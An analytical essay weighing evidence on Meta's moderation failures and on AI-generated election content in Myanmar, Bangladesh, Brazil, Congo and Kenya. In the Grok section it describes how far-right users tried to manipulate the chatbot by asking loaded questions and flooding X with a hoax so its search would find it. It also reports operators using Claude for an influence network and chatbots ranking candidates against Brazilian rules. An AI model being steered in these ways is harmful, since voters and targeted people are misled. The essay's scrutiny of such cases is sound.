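Nobody seriously disputes that Facebook hosted hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar*, phones there typically came with Facebook already installed, some plans did not charge for time spent on it, and there were 16 to 30 million accounts by 2018. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reported that the court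 found decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide. In a social media post that day, Staschen (2026) counted 37 mentions of Facebook in the judgment and quoted a finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya through the Facebook military network". That finding concerns the military's use of Facebook. The court judges only states, so it could not hold Meta, Facebook's parent company, liable.

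The evidence for slow moderation is also strong, because Facebook accepted much of it. In 2018, UN investigators called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though they said it had improved in recent months. Later that year, the consultancy BSR concluded in an assessment commissioned by Facebook that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. A shortage of Burmese speakers helps explain this. Reuters found that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese in early 2015, and Facebook said it had 99 by November 2018. Facebook also reported that, over roughly the year to November 2018, the proportion of removed hate speech in Myanmar that it had found before any user reported it rose from 13% to 63%. These figures cover only posts that Facebook removed, so they do not show how much hate speech it missed.

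Amplification is harder to prove. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Meta's systems, which favour posts that provoke reactions, had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Its most direct evidence is an internal Meta document showing that more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from the "up next" suggestions that follow another video. The document dates from 2020, three years after the killings, so it shows that Facebook's software could spread such material in Myanmar, but not how much further the incitement of 2017 travelled because of it. Only Meta's records of what it recommended that year could establish this. Meta replied to Amnesty that it supported efforts to hold the military accountable and that local civil society guided its safety work, but it did not address the point about recommendations.

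Even proof of amplification would not show how many people acted on what they saw. The UN investigators asked for a separate, independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

Newer disputes also mix complaints about slow removal with complaints about amplification. JURIST's *Amnesty International warns Meta policies may fuel violence in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that after mobs attacked the offices of two Bangladeshi newspapers, the country's telecoms regulator complained that Meta's delays in removing posts gave people more time to mobilise, while Amnesty spoke of algorithms amplifying violence. Anyone with records of when users reported the posts and when Meta removed them could check the regulator's complaint. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), a commentary by Ashley Kinseth, cites monitors who tracked 1,318 hate speech events in India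 in 2025. Videos of nearly all of these events first appeared on social media, three-quarters of them on Facebook. These figures are good evidence that platforms hosted the videos, but they don't show whether algorithms amplified them. Kinseth also describes an attack with petrol bombs on a Rohingya settlement in Malaysia in October 2026. Police believe two viral Facebook clips set off the attack.

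### The lawsuits against Meta

No court has yet decided whether Meta's software contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the United States, arguing that Facebook's design encouraged the content that led to attacks on their villages. A district court dismissed the case because they had missed a two-year deadline, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 protected Meta. This 1996 law shields online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what users post.

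The ruling assumed the women's account was true without testing it, so it neither supports nor refutes the amplification claim. Two of the three judges wrote separate concurrences, and Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, criticised the panel for casting doubt on the law it had just applied. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

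A Kenyan case over Ethiopia's civil war has moved even more slowly. Abrham Meareg says that Facebook's algorithm promoted posts calling for the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, and that some showed the professor's photograph and home address. He says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take them down. Gunmen shot his father dead in 2021. Meareg sued in 2022, and the Guardian article *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that no court had heard the case by August 2026. His complaint covers Facebook's hosting of the posts, its delay in acting on them and its amplification of them. His repeated requests could make the delay the easiest to prove.

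### Telenor and the phone records

In October 2026 Global Voices ran a story by Palatino on another lawsuit over Myanmar, against Telenor, a majority state-owned Norwegian telecoms company. The alleged harm came from handing over customers' data and, unlike in the Facebook cases, did not involve moderation.

SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* reports that after Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military regularly asked Telenor's local subsidiary for data on particular customers, including suspected opponents of the coup, and the subsidiary complied. SOMO, a Dutch research group that supports the customers' lawsuit, says the parent company sometimes recommended compliance. The plaintiffs link the data to the execution of Phyo Zeya Thaw, an opposition lawmaker, and the jailing of the activist Aung Thu, the German broadcaster DW reported. On September 17 a Norwegian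 court agreed to hear the class action, which covers at least 1,253 people and seeks about €9,000 for each, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor says its employees risked prison, torture or death if they refused.

B.T.'s *Over 1200 er med i stort søgsmål mod Telenor i Myanmar-sag* (2026) reported that Norwegian police charged Telenor that same week with breaching sanctions and with complicity in crimes against humanity. In Norway, a police charge makes a company a formal suspect and comes before any decision to prosecute.

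Accurate records put these customers in danger, just as a correct facial recognition match endangers an activist, so better Burmese-language software would not have helped them. Telenor could have reduced the risk by keeping less data, or by planning before the coup for orders it could not safely refuse.

### The Bangladeshi archivists

Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) concerns young people who collect videos of the July 2024 uprising, some of which serve as evidence at Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal. On February 15, 2026, Meta suspended the main page of the July Revolutionary Alliance, which had about 547,000 followers, citing repeated copyright violations. It later suspended, then restored, the group's backup page. Another group, The Red July, lost pages with about 300,000 and 125,000 followers after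 receiving eight to ten complaints at once.

The evidence of fraud is good. The Alliance contacted people named on complaints, who said they had not filed any. Accounts threatened the archivists beforehand, and groups later posted screenshots boasting of the removals. The Alliance does not claim to own everything it posted, so a real owner might have had a valid complaint about some of it, but these complainants apparently were not the owners.

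Whether automation was at fault is less clear. Platforms handle copyright complaints differently from hate speech. Under American law, a platform avoids liability for material it removes promptly after a complaint, which gives Meta a reason to remove material before investigating. Accumulated complaints then count against the whole page. The Red July's pages went down almost immediately, which suggests that software counted the complaints and applied a limit. But a hurried employee who accepted every properly completed form would have produced the same result. Global Voices shows that Meta failed to check who was complaining, but it does not show whether a person or a program was responsible, and it includes no reply from Meta.

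Language had little to do with the fraudulent complaints. One was about a photograph of Bhutan's prime minister, which could be reviewed without a Bengali classifier. Whether or not it uses software, Meta could make such fraud harder by verifying complainants' identities and pausing suspensions when many complaints arrive together.

### Lula's reach in Brazil

In November 2026 the Civic Media Observatory published a study by Samanta Azpurua of the claim in Brazil that Meta was covertly limiting posts favourable to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during his re-election campaign. The Observatory studies narratives and does not test the systems they describe. The Spanish version, Insurgencia Magisterial's *La búsqueda de la izquierda brasileña de «domar» a Meta* (2026), discusses the claim alongside older ones. Palestinian groups have documented removals since 2018. The right has made similar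 complaints too, and Tom Vandendriessche, a far-right Belgian politician, partly won a case over a similar hidden restriction on his account.

Meta restricted accounts on Lula's side before Brazil's election. In late September it briefly stopped his campaign page from running advertisements and would not specify which rule the page had broken, according to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026). On the same day, it removed an Instagram profile that had just published a popular video about scandals allegedly involving his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It reversed both decisions. In October Meta acknowledged that "technical issues" had reduced the reach of Lula's posts but denied favouring Bolsonaro, according to *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias* (Ribeiro, 2026).

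*Meta barra mais conteúdos pró-Lula e progressistas que pró-Flávio, aponta levantamento* (Melo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 restrictions and bans in October, which affected progressive content more often. To infer bias from this count, a researcher would need to know how much each political side posted, how much of it broke the rules, and whether one side was more likely to report being restricted. Meta holds most of these figures. A fault that affected only one candidate's reach would still harm an election, even if nobody intended it.

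### How much does language explain?

A test by Amnesty International in the same election complicates the argument that moderation fails because training data is scarce. For *Brazil* (2026), its researchers submitted 15 advertisements in Portuguese to Facebook, aimed only at Brazilians of voting age. Fourteen contained disinformation modelled on claims in circulation, and one was neutral. Amnesty concluded that Meta's review had failed to catch election disinformation. Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers and plenty of training text, so a shortage of data can hardly be the main cause. However, the sample is small, and without matching advertisements in English, the test cannot show whether Portuguese speakers get worse moderation.

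In a 2022 review for Meta, BSR compared how the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts about the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. It found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the Palestinian dialect. A company with no classifier for a language will mostly miss posts it should remove. Adding poor software can cause it to remove acceptable posts as well, as the "kalar" rule did.

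The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research group, studied content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua in reports from 2024 and 2025. Its researchers surveyed social media users and interviewed moderators, digital rights advocates and others. In the Arabic study, moderators said they had to judge posts in dialects from other parts of the Arab world. These accounts support the explanation about dialect and reviewers, but they come from people who agreed to take part and can't be used to calculate error rates.

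Large language models might reduce some of these errors because they consider the whole sentence, so they could tell a mention of a chair, or a complaint about a slur, from the slur itself. But they also learn from much more English than Burmese. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using them for a second opinion on some posts before acting, but it published no accuracy figures by language with the announcement. It also said it would wait for users to report less serious violations before acting on them. This works badly when most people who see an attack on a minority agree with it, because they are unlikely to report it.

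European Union law requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The rule covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Burmese, Swahili or Tamil.

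## AI-generated content in elections and politics

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with generative AI. Some are forgeries meant to deceive voters, but campaigns also use generative AI openly. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played supporters a speech in a clone of his voice, captioned as AI-generated from his notes.

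Labels on AI content would help little with three other problems. Automated accounts may post nothing synthetic, and deceive mainly by making a few people look like a crowd. Some users try to get a chatbot to repeat a falsehood to people who trust it. Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake, and researchers call the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend".

### From a post to a vote

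AI-generated content can change an election only if voters see it, some of them believe it, and enough of those vote differently or stay at home. A fact-check can establish that a forgery exists, but showing that people saw it requires audience data, and showing that they believed it requires a survey or similar evidence. The effect on votes is hardest to establish because researchers have to compare people who saw the content with similar people who did not.

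Suppose a forged photograph gets five million views in a country with 100 million voters. Excluding repeat views and fake accounts, perhaps two million voters saw it. If a quarter of them believe it, that is 500,000 people, most of whom already disliked the candidate it targets or will support him anyway. If 2% of the believers change their vote, the photograph changes 10,000 votes, or 0.01% of the electorate. That could still decide a close constituency if most of the 10,000 lived there.

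View counts can be faked. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes a Turkish firm's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics that let users choose how many artificial views to send to each target. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account.

### Bangladesh's February 2026 election

FactWatch, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, determined that AI had generated a photograph that began circulating on the country's social media on December 14, 2025. It appeared to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union, having tea with the man suspected of shooting Osman Hadi a few days earlier. Hadi, who later died, coordinated Inqilab Moncho, a group formed by people from the July 2024 uprising. Kayem comes from the student wing of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party,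 so the photograph seemed to link people close to the party with the suspected gunman.

In Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026), Zulker Naeen writes that this photograph "would majorly influence" the February 12 vote, but he offers no evidence for this. He doesn't report how many people saw, shared or believed the photograph, or whether it changed anyone's vote. He also doesn't say which tool the forger used, or whether the forger started from real pictures of the two men.

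FactWatch also checked an image that seemed to show a dog sitting on Hadi's grave. DigiBanglaTech's *Fake Photos, Fabricated Footage Flood Social Media* describes how FactWatch used a reverse image search to find the original photograph on a student Facebook page, then compared the two. FactWatch next used SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the invisible watermark that the company embeds in its own AI images. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that AI was used, but not finding it means little, since the forger may have used another company's software.

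Naeen has better evidence that many forgeries existed, citing a study of fact-checks that identified 72 cases of AI-manipulated content between December and February. Some images showed Tarique Rahman, leader of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and now prime minister, digging a field with a spade and shaking hands with children. One video showed Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's former prime minister, endorsing Sheikh Hasina, whom the 2024 uprising had removed from power. Twenty cases were false quotations on "photocards", the graphics Bangladeshi news outlets use to share a headline or quote.

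The study counts 47 cases as targeting the BNP and 13 as targeting Jamaat. Naeen treats these as attacks, though a picture of a candidate helping in a field looks more like flattery and could have come from a supporter.

His description of the election as "AI-saturated" is also doubtful, because a study that collects only AI cases cannot show what share of all falsehoods involved AI. An essay in the Dhaka Tribune covers 94 false claims that FactWatch checked between December 11 and February 17. Only 16% involved AI-generated content, while 31% had no source material, 24% took content out of context, and 21% were fake photocards. Photocards explain part of the disagreement, since the essay counts them separately and Naeen includes those that he says forgers edited with AI. Anyone with ordinary image software can put a false quotation beside a broadcaster's logo, so the use of AI to edit a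 card is weak evidence that the forgery depended on it.

Tohidul Islam Raso, of the fact-checking group Dismislab, analysed 528 false claims about the election. Even if those claims included all 72 of Naeen's cases, AI would account for about 14% of them. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so these figures don't describe everything voters saw. Naeen writes that the volume of AI content "overwhelmed fact-checking capacity", but 72 completed checks are roughly one a day across several organisations.

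The election result doesn't support a large effect either. The BNP, the most frequent target, won by a landslide, though the forgeries may have cost it some votes. Someone could argue that the tea photograph helped the BNP by hurting Jamaat. The ban on Hasina's Awami League, the previous ruling party, had a much larger and better documented influence, since it kept the BNP's main rival off the ballot.

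Some evidence suggests that forgeries about the Hadi case fooled people. In March 2026, after Indian police arrested two suspects, the newspaper Jugantor and several other outlets published a picture of the men in custody. The arrests were real, but Noshin Tabassum of Dismislab found that the picture was AI-generated. If editors accepted it, ordinary readers probably did too. But this was a different image, and it appeared after the election. Fahmidul Haque, a media researcher quoted by Jago News, plausibly suggests that someone who sees only one piece of content may be confused and vote accordingly. He does not estimate how many people did.

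According to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026), candidates in Bangladesh had to register their social media accounts in advance, and the Election Commission forbade using AI for misleading or defamatory material. Dismislab asked officials how they were enforcing this and received no reply. Registering candidates' accounts would not identify someone who posts forgeries anonymously.

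### The Lula hoax and Grok

On October 16, 2026, nine days before Brazil's presidential run-off, Global Voices published an article by its fact-checking partner Aos Fatos about extremists on X who spread a false story linking President Lula to child abuse. Aos Fatos monitored 1,819 posts and found that far-right users had tried to manipulate Grok, the chatbot built into X.

Users can call on Grok in a public conversation, and it can search recent posts on X for its answer. They can influence that answer by asking a question that assumes a hoax is true, or by repeating the hoax in so many posts that Grok finds it when it searches. They can also ask many times and share a screenshot of only the one answer that is useful to them.

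The attempts described in Global Voices' summary of the study do not show that Grok's answers changed. To establish that, researchers would have to ask Grok the same neutral questions before and during the campaign, many times and from new accounts, because chatbots' answers vary anyway. The summary also gives the number of posts without the rule for choosing them. A search for the hoax's own vocabulary would collect posts repeating it along with posts mocking or debunking it, and would miss posts that used a coded phrase. The figure of 1,819 is the number of posts Aos Fatos examined, and does not measure how many people believed the hoax or how common it was on X.

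Users do bring Grok into political arguments. Vasconcelos, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) analysed 525 replies to study how people on X used it before Portugal's May 2025 election. Chatbots can also give improper political answers without anyone manipulating them. Brazil prohibited them from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. Weeks later, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three offered rankings, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The options ChatGPT called "technically" best included a governor who had ruled out running. A biased answer about Lula would therefore not prove that the far-right users had succeeded.

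### Lupa's count

Lupa, another Brazilian fact-checking organisation, found 1,423 AI-made posts about the election between the start of the campaign on August 16 and October 24, and 54% of them had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The total averages about 20 posts a day.

Lupa and Aos Fatos counted different things, so their totals can't be added or compared. Lupa counted AI-made posts on any election subject, while Aos Fatos followed one hoax, which people could spread by typing. Labels also don't show whether a post is deceptive, since an obvious cartoon may lack one and a labelled video can still contain a lie.

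Neither count measures persuasion, since a single forgery that ten million people see could matter more than 1,422 that nobody opens. *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis* (Bortolon, 2026), written for Aos Fatos, is more useful for audience size. It describes "AI farms", a network of 255 profiles that promoted the Bolsonaro family and attacked Brazil's Supreme Court. The network's more than 1,000 posts had 58 million views. Many of those views could have come from the same people watching repeatedly, and supporters of Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's opponent, were presumably more likely than others to follow such profiles.

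A poll comes closer to measuring belief. Diniz (2026), in *12% dos brasileiros dizem que Lula é um clone*, reports that about one Brazilian in eight claims to believe that a clone or double has replaced the president. Accounts with millions of followers share videos promoting the theory, which encourages people to treat genuine footage of Lula as fake. But some respondents may have been joking or expressing dislike, and the story dates from just after the 2022 election, so the 2026 campaign's AI videos can't account for its popularity. Most people who believe it were probably never going to vote for Lula, who won the run-off on October 25.

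### The Congolese operation

In *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed*, Jean Sovon reports for Global Voices on a network that published political stories about the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found that one account was using Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites. Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

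The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of fake journalists. The operators rewrote real news with a political slant, sometimes slanting it in opposite directions for different audiences. On September 11, 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Articles on Congo usually supported its government, especially on mineral deals and Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

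Anthropic describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, although the 318 Congolese articles were less than 4% of the total. The Congo page was the operation's most popular account in its early weeks, but much of its early following came from fake personas. Anthropic found little engagement from real readers. This may be why local journalists had not noticed the network, and it makes an effect on Congolese opinion unlikely. Congolese readers could learn of the operation from coverage such as RFI's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, which named their country among those affected.

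Anthropic could see the instructions that the operators gave Claude, and that a single account was behind sites that looked unrelated. A reporter who found two of these partisan sites might have worked out from their web registration records and near-identical articles that they were connected, but not how their owners produced the text.

Reporters have also found misuse of Claude that Anthropic had missed. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traced invoices for the two chatbots to a Russian influence operative in the Central African Republic. Anthropic acknowledges that a tip from these investigators led it to the operation, which used Claude to write material for a local radio station. Anthropic rated the operation's spread two categories above that of the Congolese network. The radio station already had listeners, while the Congolese network had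 to find readers for its invented news sites.

Anthropic's account of its own product is limited, partly because the company chooses which cases to publish and says they are not typical. It sees only what people do with Claude, so it could miss work that the same operators did with another chatbot. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations behind its conclusions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. It draws attention to requests that Claude refused and says that it stopped the Congolese network early. But its report covers operations that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network was still running at least eleven weeks after the matching articles of September 11. Anthropic published a sample of the sites' addresses, so others can check their content and timing, but the link to the agency is much harder for an outsider to confirm.

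### AI in Kenya's protests

Cecilia Maundu's *How Kenyans are using AI during protests*, published by Global Voices in July 2025, described the protest movement as "a digital insurrection powered by artificial intelligence". During the protests against a tax bill a year earlier, Kenyan developers had built one chatbot that answered questions about the bill and another that listed corruption scandals involving politicians. A tool that explains a long bill can help people decide whether to oppose it.

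Describing the Kenyan tax protests as "powered by" AI probably exaggerates AI's role, since people were angry about taxes and had other ways to organise. The chatbots could also make mistakes, and a false corruption allegation would harm the politician it named. But these tools helped citizens question their government, and a ban on political uses of AI would have removed them too. In December 2024, several young Kenyans disappeared after posting satirical images of President William Ruto, some of them AI-generated. Human rights groups blamed the police, who denied involvement.

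### Experiments on persuasion

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed research on generative AI and elections and concluded that fears of large effects went beyond the evidence. Voters have limited attention and settled loyalties, and already encounter more political messages than they can absorb. Making falsehoods easier to produce does not remove these obstacles to persuasion. The argument fits Bangladesh and the Congolese network well.

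Conversations with chatbots can shift voters' support for a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting factual claims and evidence, some of which were inaccurate.

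These experiments measured stated preferences among people who had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to get its opponents to talk to its chatbot. They also tested long exchanges of argument, not forged photographs, so they are not evidence for Naeen's claim about the picture of Kayem. They make the attempts on Grok more worrying, because people already ask it questions. If those attempts worked, they could matter more than many forged images.

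### Harassment and trust

Some harms do not depend on whether the content changes any votes. Kayem faced a false association with a shooting, and forgers made pictures of Hadi opening his eyes in hospital while his family waited for news. The Bangladeshi nonprofit Activate Rights found that people had used AI to make explicit images of women running for office, according to IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026). Such images humiliate the candidate and may deter other women from standing. Activate Rights also found videos that can frighten families, in which invented members of religious minorities claimed to be in danger or warned of expulsion to India if people did not vote for Jamaat.

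The argument about lost trust is reasonable but less well supported. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested what happens when politicians falsely call a true scandal misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the tactic helped politicians against written reports but did little against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media. They ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so the tactic may now work better against genuine video.

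A more specific concern is trust in election results. Raso found that after polling day in Bangladesh, false claims shifted to whether the winners had won legitimately. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, reports that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede in Brazil and said he would seek to annul the run-off. She describes avatars of fake analysts among the campaign's falsehoods, but Bolsonaro's complaint did not depend on AI and centred on a court decision to keep polling stations open longer.
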